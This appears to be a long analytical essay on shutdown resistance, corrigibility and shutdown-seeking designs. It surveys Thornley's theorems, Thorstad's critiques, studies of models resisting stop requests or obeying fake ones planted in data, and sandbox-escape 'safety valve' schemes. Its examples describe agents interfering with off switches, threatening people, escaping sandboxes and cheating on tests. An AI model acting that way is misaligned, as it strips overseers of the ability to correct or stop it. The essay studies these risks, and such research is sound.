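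Better training methods seem to be more retargetable. An older learning algorithm, DQN, could not get out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could make it leave. A later one, Go-Explore, explores much better, so changing the reward can send it to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the same will hold in the real world. They suggest that the weak agents of 2022 were safe because they could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. If they are right, training that makes agents more competent also removes what kept them safe.

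### A gain of 1.6

We can't learn much about a particular agent by counting reward functions. Thornley starts instead from one agent's preferences. The agent can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, and it has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects someone to press it with probability g. It can interfere, which lowers the probability to f, or try to get the button pressed, which raises the probability to h.

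Thornley's First Theorem is that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed (a shutdown-averse agent) will reliably interfere to keep it unpressed, and one that prefers it pressed (a shutdown-seeking agent) will reliably try to get it pressed. Most of the theorem's conditions require only that the agent's preferences be consistent. For instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, and it must prefer a higher chance of a better outcome. It must also plan ahead by predicting its own later choices. Critics most dispute the condition that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

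An expected-utility example shows how much is at stake for the agent. Suppose it values continuing at U = 10 and shutdown at P = 2, with g = 0.3 and f = 0.1.

Leaving the button alone: gP + (1 − g)U = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6

Interfering: fP + (1 − f)U = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2

The gain from interfering is the difference between the two:

(g − f)(U − P) = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6

An agent that maximises expected utility will interfere if the utility it gives up to do so is less than 1.6. Greater capability tends to raise this threshold through both bracketed terms.

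| Agent | g | f | U | P | Gain from interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect the button | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The example | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Always succeeds in interfering | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Always succeeds, and achieves three times as much by continuing | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Prefers shutdown | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | −1.6 |

The top row describes MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which Thornley cites as an agent that is easy to shut down. MuZero cannot affect whether people turn it off, so its preferences about shutdown, if it has any, make no difference. A more capable agent has more influence over the shutdown button, which lowers f, and can achieve more if it keeps running, which raises U.

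People can also raise the gain by being more cautious. If they become more willing to press the button when the agent is more capable, g might rise to 0.6. With f still at 0.1, the gain grows from 1.6 to 4. People who shut the agent down more often therefore also need to protect the button better.

Patience has a similar effect. According to Thornley's Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will give up more. Suppose the decision about the button is ten steps away. An agent that discounts each step by 10 percent values the gain of 1.6 at about 0.56 today, while one that discounts by 1 percent values it at about 1.45. Developers have a commercial reason to train patience because they want agents that can work towards distant results.

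The sign changes when P exceeds U. The agent in the bottom row loses by interfering and would rather have the button pressed. If it could raise the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.9, it would gain (h − g)(P − U) = 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and here too a more capable agent could do so more reliably. Capability therefore affects the size of the incentive, while its direction depends on the agent's goals. Designers can choose the sign, as they can with a reactor's temperature coefficient, and some have proposed goals that deliberately make P exceed U. An agent that is exactly indifferent has no reason to touch the button, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether it is pressed.

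### Useful is not the same as pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad has written two critiques of the way people use these arguments to predict disaster. One of them, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates three claims that are often conflated: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The prediction of disaster needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Agents with several goals can choose not to pursue something useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

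Thorstad objects that the counting is little evidence of how likely an agent is to have each set of values. A person choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her has one good option and one bad one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of bad options and of shuffled value systems that favour crime, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit a crime. A related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar has the same weakness, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, however strangely that function behaves elsewhere. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal albino ones.

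Another of Thorstad's examples shows that the count depends on how one describes shutdown. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The theorem now favours entering Dreamland, since it offers the most options. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, Dreamland is an easy fix for shutdown resistance. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown under another name, the number of states does not matter. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the counting theorems, though it does not affect Thornley's theorem, which does not rely on counting states.

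Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025). As Thorstad reports it, Gallow agrees that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering people might close options off, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Gallow argues that showing agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires a substantial assumption about what they want.

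*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) applies the same reasoning to shutdown. An agent that resists shutdown in some situations might still accept it when its actions are about to cause a catastrophe and people are urgently asking it to stop. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, and an agent may care about human wishes as well as its task. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something foul than not, but drops it when told to.

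In Thornley's terms, the request changes U. Suppose the agent in the example takes an urgent request to mean there is a 10 percent chance that continuing would cause a disaster worth −100. The value of continuing falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. This is below the 2 it assigns to shutdown, so it prefers to stop. It would prefer to stop at any chance of disaster above about 7 percent.

The calculation works only if the agent counts the disaster as a loss and trusts the person warning it. If it thinks the person has a 5 percent chance of being right, continuing is worth 4.5 and it still prefers to interfere. A more capable agent may understand a warning better, but it may also have more reason to trust its own judgement over the person's. This restraint could therefore weaken as the agent's abilities increasingly exceed ours.

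Thorstad thinks greater capability should help, because capable models understand morality and instructions well. He cites a conversation in which GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours. This is weak evidence about conduct, since a model can describe the right action and then take a different one during a long task. His case against assuming catastrophic resistance is much stronger, but it gives no reason to expect agents to become more willing to stop as they become more capable. Thorstad also warns that some technical fixes for resistance carry a high safety tax.

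### What models do when someone asks them to stop

Training can give an agent the preference that the counting argument failed to establish. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent with an unfinished task may treat shutdown as an obstacle. To test this, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and warned each model partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

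Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67 percent, and telling it to put shutdown above every other instruction lowered the rate to 2 percent.

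Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined whether the models were protecting themselves or were confused about what to do. When they added exact directions for complying to the strengthened instruction, resistance disappeared in three leading models. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would erase the model so that a more capable system could replace it. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that, so the result fits a conflict between instructions better than a drive to survive.

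Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task in which continuing did no harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. But that was true only when the models were told to comply; without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time. An operator who forgets the instruction will see more resistance, whether or not the model has any interest in its own survival.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), co-authored by Thornley, is a much larger evaluation. It took records of agents at work, inserted a request to stop at one of ten points, and recorded how a model responded. The records came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The evaluation covered seven models and six kinds of request,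 for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

Non-compliance, which includes postponing shutdown, refusing it or carrying on regardless, was 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The rates were usually much higher in a smaller set of trials without the signature check. In another 32 trials per model, the researchers hid a fake stop request in the data the agent was reading, so the agent should have kept working. The Terminal-Bench results show both failures to stop and mistaken stops.

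| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

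A model that stops readily for its operator also tends to stop for an impostor if it can't check who is asking. An owner whose agent kept halting because of text in a spreadsheet would want it to be harder to stop. Signatures reduce this conflict between stopping for the operator and resisting impostors, but do not remove it. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

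The models' stated reasons for not stopping mostly concerned the work or the request. In 39 percent of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious, and in 22 percent it put the task first. Some models were warned that the budget was exhausted and told to stop at once, but took the warning as a reason to finish quickly. The figures also include some misunderstandings. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

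### Is there a trend with capability?

The two studies found different relationships between capability and resistance. In the maths test, the most capable models resisted most. In ShutdownMod, when signatures were available, Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, had the highest resistance rate on Terminal-Bench, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest of the seven models, almost always complied. Without signatures, the order changed again, and the rates were 23 percent for Fable 5 and about 4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

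Neither study compared models that differ only in capability. The models come from different companies, which may have trained them differently on requests to stop, and rewording the request can change one model's rate of resisting shutdown from 72 percent to 2 percent. The low rates for recent models are encouraging evidence that training can reduce resistance, but they don't show how capability affects it when training is held fixed. Complying with shutdown doesn't imply good behaviour in general, since GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated in METR's tests.

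A model may also comply because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were much less likely to recognise the trials built from real conversations as tests. Four of the seven models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, complied every time in those trials, so test recognition is less likely to explain their compliance. Still, the models were responding to replayed records and gave up little by stopping.

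ShutdownMod comes closer to measuring a coefficient within a single run, because it varied how far the agent had got before the request arrived. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start to 1.2 percent near the end, and from 1.6 to 6.1 percent for DeepSeek. The agents became less likely to stop the more they had done, which is the opposite of a self-limiting effect. Part of the rise came from models that said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, however, the rate peaked at 4.5 percent around the middle and fell to 1.9 percent by the end. Much of that fall came from Qwen, which was less suspicious of later requests.

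### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI's own goals could give it a reason to limit its capability. An AI building a more capable successor could not be sure that the successor would share its goals, which is the same problem people face now. If the successor wanted something else, it would be a powerful rival, so a prudent AI might decide not to build it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the more usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

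An AI would not avoid the danger by changing itself. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that an AI whose goals shifted during an upgrade would want to keep the new ones. It might catch the shift in time if it had solved interpretability, the problem of reading a model's goals from its internal workings.

The argument for restraint depends on q, the chance that the successor keeps the AI's goals. Suppose a faithful successor is worth 50 to the AI, an unfaithful one −50, and building nothing 10. Building is then worth 50q − 50(1 − q), which exceeds 10 only if q is above 0.6, so an AI that estimated q at 0.5 would not build. If the two successors were instead worth 500 and −500, the threshold would fall to 0.51, so a more powerful successor does not automatically make an AI more cautious. Restraint grows with capability only if larger improvements are also harder to align.

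Greater capability could just as easily remove the reason to stop. A more capable AI might be better at alignment, and once it could read and preserve its own goals, q would approach 1. An AI with a simple goal might manage this sooner than people could, because a simple goal is easier to specify and check than human values. Some improvements also carry little risk. An AI can copy itself exactly, or run the same model on faster hardware, and gain a great deal of capability without changing its goals.

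In an interview with Lawfare, Salib said that self-improvement is less dangerous if AIs can recognise its risks before they can improve themselves. But models already help to build their successors, and there is no sign that worries about the successors' goals are slowing them down. Competition would also favour AIs that lack such worries. If one model declined to help, its developer could train it to be more cooperative or use a different one.

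Even where Salib's restraint did hold, it would depend on the AI's decision, and so would fail the test that a limit must work without anyone deciding to apply it. This restraint could also make the AI harder to control. An AI that refuses to build a successor because it wants to protect its present goals has the same reason to resist attempts to retrain or replace it.

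## Can an AI be given goals that are satisfied by stopping?

If capability mostly magnifies whatever preference about shutdown an agent already has, designers could try to give it a better preference. The obvious way is to set a goal the agent can finish, leaving it nothing more to do. This restrains weak agents better than strong ones, because a strong agent can easily keep making sure it has succeeded. Making shutdown itself the goal has the opposite effect, because a more capable agent gets itself shut down more reliably. Among proposals about goals, this comes closest to a negative coefficient, but it also gives the agent a reason to misbehave so that somebody will switch it off.

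### Finishing a job and being sure of it

An agent that maximises expected utility gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and picks the action with the highest total. Its utility is bounded if the numbers can never pass some ceiling, but a ceiling alone does not make a goal satiable. If n paperclips are worth 1 − 1/(n + 1), each extra paperclip adds some value and the total never reaches 1. The goal is satiable if a thousand or more paperclips are worth 1 and any fewer are worth 0, because paperclips after the thousandth add no value.

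Such an agent should stop at a thousand paperclips, but it can never be certain that it has made them. If it is 99 percent sure, its expected utility is 0.99, so further effort can add at most 0.01, and it stops if the effort would use up more utility than that. Greater capability reduces the utility used up. In the table below, each recount of the paperclips halves the remaining doubt, and the agent keeps counting as long as the next recount would add more utility than it uses up.

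| Cost of one recount | Recounts before the agent stops | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | about 1 in 820,000 |
| 0 | no limit | shrinks towards zero |

Thirteen recounts would do no harm, but the 0.01 limits only how much the agent will give up, and a more capable agent can achieve more within that limit. A weak agent might get one recount, while a very strong one might get a guarded warehouse, or power over anyone who could take the paperclips away. The tendency to stop weakens as capability grows, so this feedback has the wrong sign.

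*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) calls this behaviour entrenchment. It shows that entrenchment arises when an agent maximises expected utility, always considers failure possible and cares only about reaching its goal. Rewording the goal helps a little. An agent that wants exactly a thousand paperclips has no reason to make spares, but it can still recount them forever. Adding a deadline makes the agent stop only if it is certain of the time.

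Another approach is to stop the agent from maximising. A satisficer (the economist Herbert Simon's term) accepts any plan that is good enough. With a threshold of 0.95, it would stop at 99 percent certainty, however easy a recount became. But the threshold rules out only plans that score below it. Seizing a factory or building a second AI that maximises paperclips would pass, and nothing makes the satisficer prefer a milder plan. A more capable satisficer can think of more of these extreme plans.

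Developers can already train agents to aim for a fixed amount. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a running total of its rewards, called its stock, alongside its view of the game. An agent that has learned to finish with a stock near zero tries to win by five points if its stock starts at −5. In the video game Pong, one trained agent could reach various scores depending on its starting stock. Aiming for a moderate score did not mean doing less, though, because the agent still has to play the game out and may need to lose some points on purpose.

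Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, quantilizing, limits how unusual the agent's choices can be. It starts from a source of ordinary plans, such as those a person might make for the same job. The quantilizer ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction, q. With q = 0.01 and a thousand human plans, it picks one of the best ten. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person, so

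expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the person

If one human plan in a million would be disastrous, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000. For a single choice, this bound holds however capable the agent is. The bound is much looser if the agent quantilizes each step of a long plan separately, because two steps can multiply the risk by 10,000 and three by a million. Quantilizing is a cap rather than feedback, because the owner sets q and the agent does not become more inclined to stop as its abilities grow. An owner who wants better plans has to lower q, which loosens the bound.

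### Penalising too much as well as too little

Animals rarely maximise anything for long. A thirsty animal drinks until it has had enough, and drinking far more would harm it. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis, and the target value of each quantity its set point. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a theory by Keramati and Gutkin that turns set points into rewards. The agent has a drive, d, which measures how far its internal state is from the set points. With two quantities, the simplest version is the ordinary distance between two points:

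d = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²]

Here h₁ and h₂ are the current values and h₁* and h₂* are the set points. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so overshooting a set point brings a negative reward.

Suppose a robot's targets are 100 paperclips and 100 units of battery charge. It has 60 paperclips and 70 units of charge, so it is 40 and 30 short, and its drive, the straight-line distance from the targets, is 50. Its reward for an action is the resulting reduction in drive. If it makes paperclips in batches of ten, using negligible charge, the four batches it needs bring rewards of 7.6, 6.4, 4.4 and 1.6. A fifth would bring −1.6. Fully recharging the battery would now bring 30, so the robot switches to that. Once it has met both targets, any change in either quantity would increase its drive.

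The incentive to continue weakens as the work proceeds and then reverses, much like the effect of a temperature coefficient. Like a coefficient, it can only bring the robot to a steady state, not switch it off. If someone takes ten paperclips, the robot starts work again. An agent that plans ahead will try to prevent the loss. Yoshida and colleagues explain that agents trained on these rewards learn to minimise deviations over the long run, including ones that have not happened yet. In one simulation, an animal learned to start shivering when a bell signalled that cold was coming. A capable AI could remove the sources of disturbance, which might include people. It might also resist shutdown, because it could not correct anything while switched off.

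A squared penalty also brings back endless checking, because it counts uncertainty as a deviation. If the robot's count is right on average but typically off by two, its expected penalty is 4, and it can remove all of that by counting exactly and correcting the difference. The penalty also grows without limit, from 1 for being one paperclip short to a million for being a thousand short, so an agent far from its set point may take extreme measures to get back. Someone who understood this could manipulate the agent by pushing one of its quantities out of range.

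Roland Pihlakas, a researcher who advocates goals of this kind, argues that having many set points helps with these problems. An agent that put all its resources into guarding its paperclips would neglect its other targets, and if safety checks bring diminishing returns, it will eventually stop checking. Critics object that an agent that finds effort slightly unpleasant could, with almost no effort, rent a server and run a copy of itself that doesn't. Pihlakas replies that the agent should count the copy's side effects as its own, since they would disturb its other set points. This works only if the designers included those set points.

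Present models do not behave this way by default. In benchmarks that Pihlakas and a colleague published in 2025, language models had to keep simple quantities near a target over many steps. They often succeeded at first but then began pushing a quantity ever higher, and with several targets they tended to neglect all but one. Standard reinforcement learning agents also did poorly on related tests. The language models had only been told about the targets, not trained on rewards with set points, so the results show that general ability alone does not produce homeostasis, but not that such training would fail. Models have also changed a great deal since then.

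### An agent that prefers its own end

An agent whose goal is shutdown has no reason to check afterwards that it has succeeded, because it is no longer running. The mathematics behind this idea comes from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a study of AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run it. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 100 percent. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent has died and observes nothing. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero.

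Because death is worth 0, adding the same amount to every reward can change whether an agent prefers to live or die. Such a change normally has no effect on behavior, since the agent's options keep the same order. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 a step and discounts each later step by a further 10 percent, so that living on is worth 0.6/0.1, or 6. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of living on to −4 but leaves death at 0, so the agent now prefers to die. In general, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative.

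Martin and colleagues suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a tripwire. The agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. Nobody would need to define a forbidden level of ability or watch for it. They add that such an agent is a safety risk, and that a relatively safe means of self-destruction would be hard to design.

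Their results for learning agents add a complication. An agent can never observe its own death, so every risk it survives makes the world look safer to it. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that its off switch works half the time and a 50 percent chance that the switch never works. After three failed presses, it puts the chance that the switch ever works at 11 percent. A shutdown-seeking agent with an unreliable switch could therefore give up on it and look for a more drastic way to shut itself down.

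### Making the agent earn its shutdown

An agent that switched itself off at once would be safe but useless. Goldstein and Robinson propose obstacles to shutdown that the agent can overcome either by doing what people ask or by using a dangerous ability. If designers are worried about hacking, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it in exchange for completed work. If they are worried about internet access, they could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

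Suppose the agent thinks that a month of good work has a 90 percent chance of getting it shut down, while trying to crack the safe has a 1 percent chance. It does the work. If its hacking improves until trying the safe has a 95 percent chance, it opens the safe and switches itself off. Greater ability makes this agent more likely to stop, whereas it had the opposite effect on the paperclip counter.

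Conitzer (2026) works out the idea in more detail in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. In this design, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it. The outer one is as strong as designers can make it. A simple, reliable off switch sits between the two. The AI's main goal is to reach the switch, and its second-best goal is to be helpful. To guard against manipulation, designers might have the inner sandbox open when the AI solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, provided the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person.

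The AI stops altogether once it is capable enough to escape the inner sandbox, but no feedback limits it before then. The arrangement therefore acts more like a reactor trip than a negative reactivity coefficient. An ordinary trip needs a sensor, which a clever AI may try to fool. This one is triggered by the AI's own ability to escape, and the AI's goal is met when the mechanism works.

To show how hard the scheme would be to make foolproof, Conitzer lists the assumptions needed to prove that it would stop anyone from ever building a dangerous AI. Suppose an AI's hacking and persuasion skills are each scored from 0 to 10, and either skill lets it open the inner sandbox at 5 and becomes dangerous at 8. Developers must test an AI that falls between those levels before they build a stronger one. That AI must immediately choose to shut down, and the developers must stop there. If the hacking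 score jumps from 4 to 9 between one model and the next, there is no warning. If the designers thought only of hacking, an AI that scores 3 for hacking and 9 for persuasion may never reach the switch, and it can manipulate people instead.

### Getting switched off by other means

People want to switch off an AI that misbehaves, so a shutdown-seeking agent can reach its goal by misbehaving, as Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015. In the example above, a month of work has a 90 percent chance of success. If a frightening threat would get the agent shut down today with 99 percent certainty, the threat is the better plan. Greater capability brings the agent closer to the off switch, but it also makes its threats more convincing.

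Goldstein and Robinson reply that people can learn from this failure. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers can change the setup and try again. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which people cut the AI's computing power until it is nearly off and can't hurry the process. The agent would then do better by working than by misbehaving. This is a reasonable answer to misbehaviour that is only a nuisance. It is less convincing for serious threats, because people facing a threatened disaster will want the AI off at once, and the agent can predict that they will.

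The agent might also shut itself down destructively, for example with a bomb that destroys its computers and kills everyone nearby. Goldstein and Robinson mention an especially bad case, in which the agent regards every copy of itself as part of itself and so tries to destroy them all. Defining the goal more narrowly helps. Conitzer's version of the goal is to press the shutdown button and be shut down by it, because an agent that only had to press the button could keep running, and one that only had to shut down could use any method. An agent that wants to be off permanently may also have reason to stop people from switching it on again. Goldstein and Robinson think it would usually judge a simple shutdown attempt more reliable than first disempowering humanity, because people could resist being disempowered. This depends on how capable the agent is compared with the people.

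### What the agent leaves behind

Shutting one agent down does little good if it has left others running. An agent that must produce paperclips before people will switch it off might build specialised AIs to help, and these need not have shutdown as a goal. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the agent would have Salib's reason for caution about successors, and so would build safe helpers, probably ones that also seek shutdown. But that reason covers only what the helpers do before the agent's own shutdown, because what they do afterwards makes no difference to its goal.

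Selection is another problem. Agents with the goal of stopping shut down, while any copies that have lost that goal keep running, so over time the remaining agents would tend to be those in which the safeguard had failed.

Conitzer raises the possibility that a shutdown-seeking AI might delay its own shutdown to help other AIs with theirs. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should consider what its decision implies about similar agents elsewhere. An AI following such a theory could reason that if it helps, others like it probably help too, which would make its own shutdown more likely. Conitzer thinks careful wording of the goal might prevent this, but the example shows how a goal as simple as stopping could lead a sophisticated agent to act on a wide scale.

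### Valuing the button more than the shutdown

To train an agent to seek shutdown, developers could put a shutdown button in its training environment and reward the agent for pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson warn that the agent may come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. It would then want to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that rewarding a means even slightly as if it were an end can ruin an agent's behaviour. The paper does not discuss shutdown. In its example, an agent passes through an unpleasant state, worth −1, to reach a valuable goal, then waits a long time before it can try again. If the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, each cycle lasts 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. But if the training reward wrongly values the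 unpleasant state at 1, a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent maximises that reward by staying there. It then collects a training reward of 1 a step, while its true score is −1 a step, the worst possible.

Shutdown is an extreme case of a goal the agent cannot revisit, because it ends all further reward. If shutdown is worth 20 and standing next to the button is worth 0.1 a step, a patient agent that expects to run for more than 200 steps gains more by standing there than by shutting down. It then has a reason to resist shutdown. A small training error like this would reverse the sign of the feedback, and the agent might still appear to be trying to reach the button.

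### Who would leave the valve in place?

An agent that keeps trying to switch itself off gets less work done. Conitzer expects this loss to be small, because designers can set up the agent so that after a short attempt it does better by getting on with its task. But a company might skip the safeguard to avoid even a small loss. A sudden shutdown could also harm people who have come to rely on an AI that had never before managed to switch itself off. Conitzer therefore prefers obstacles that an AI either overcomes at once or never overcomes.

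Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the safety tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs only while testing a development process. Once the process has proved safe, developers could use it to build commercial AIs with ordinary goals. They acknowledge that the AIs people use would have no tripwire.

The developers' response to a successful shutdown matters most. If a valuable AI switches itself off, its owners can strengthen the inner sandbox a little and restart it. Each time they do this, a more capable AI can keep running, until one can do harm before it finds the switch. Conitzer fears that competing developers would do this. The valve therefore fails the test that its owner should not be able to remove it easily, and no engineering inside the AI can fix that. The agent may be less willing to lose the goal, since it would then be less likely to shut down. This would help against tampering,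 but the agent would also resist its developers when they had a good reason to retrain it.

### Agents that do not mind either way

Other researchers prefer an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. Elliott Thornley's theorem shows how preferences about a shutdown button lead agents to interfere with it. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. This is called POST-agency, from "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Such an agent tries to do as well as possible in both short and long runs, but has no preference between a short run and a long one.

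Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in 2026 on small grids, where an agent moves from square to square collecting coins and can press a button that changes how long the game lasts. They scored the agents on two measures. One is neutrality:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. The measure is highest when every length is equally likely, and its maximum is 1 when there are two possible lengths. The other measure, usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

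Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a large safety tax. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers two. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects two, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. Both score perfectly on usefulness. The loss can be much greater when there are more possible lengths. If there are ten and only the longest leaves time to finish a job, a fully neutral agent finishes it one time in ten. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they would be richer for not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for it. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that it can extend the game.

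Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. A defender could add that safety requires giving up the lost coins, because an agent that will extend its run to collect more is the kind that resists shutdown. The loss also arises mainly when the agent controls how long it runs, so neutrality need not reduce usefulness much if the operator decides when to stop. Thorstad's point still matters for agents that manage long projects alone, because deciding to continue is part of their work. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely those agents are to resist shutdown without neutrality, a likelihood that Thorstad thinks others have overestimated.

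Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to avoid the tax. An agent is corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent people from changing its goal or shutting it down. Hudson criticises POST-agency for its performance cost and for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The alternative first gives the agent a free way to refuse shutdown, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing the request. It then rewards each action as though the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

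new reward = Q(action, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts

Q is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal. The agent is also myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward for its present action. Suppose a robot has to cross a square where it may receive a shutdown signal, and it can take a detour to disable the signal. With a bonus of 0.1, the values might be as follows.

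| What the robot does | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there and refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight there and accepts shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Disables the signal first and refuses | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the signal first and accepts | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight there and accepts shutdown if the signal comes. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed agent pursues its original goal as well as the untransformed one until the first shutdown request arrives. The method also worked on small grids. When Hudson applied it to language models through their instructions alone, the models disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown much less often. The bonus discourages preventing shutdown only when doing so lowers the agent's reward, so designers have to make sure that it always does. If the theorem carries over to large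 models, it answers the claim that removing resistance must greatly reduce performance, but not Thorstad's criticism of POST-agency itself.

A third design gives shutdown instructions absolute priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose an agent that compares its options first by whether they obey the instruction and only then by how well they do the task. No gain from continuing, however large, could outweigh disobedience. But a strict priority can bring back endless checking, because if there is always some tiny chance that the agent has missed an instruction, reducing that chance comes before useful work.

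None of these designs gives the agent a tendency to stop. A neutral agent with two possible lengths chooses each half the time, however capable it becomes, and Hudson's bonus stays at δ. In reactor terms, the coefficient is zero. That is much better than a positive one, but someone still has to notice the danger and ask the agent to stop.

### Does a willingness to stop survive small changes?

Developers test an agent in one setting and release it in another, so a disposition to stop is of little use if a slight change destroys it. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied mathematically whether such a disposition survives slight changes. They treat shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent cannot leave once it enters, and count an agent as safe if it reaches that set.

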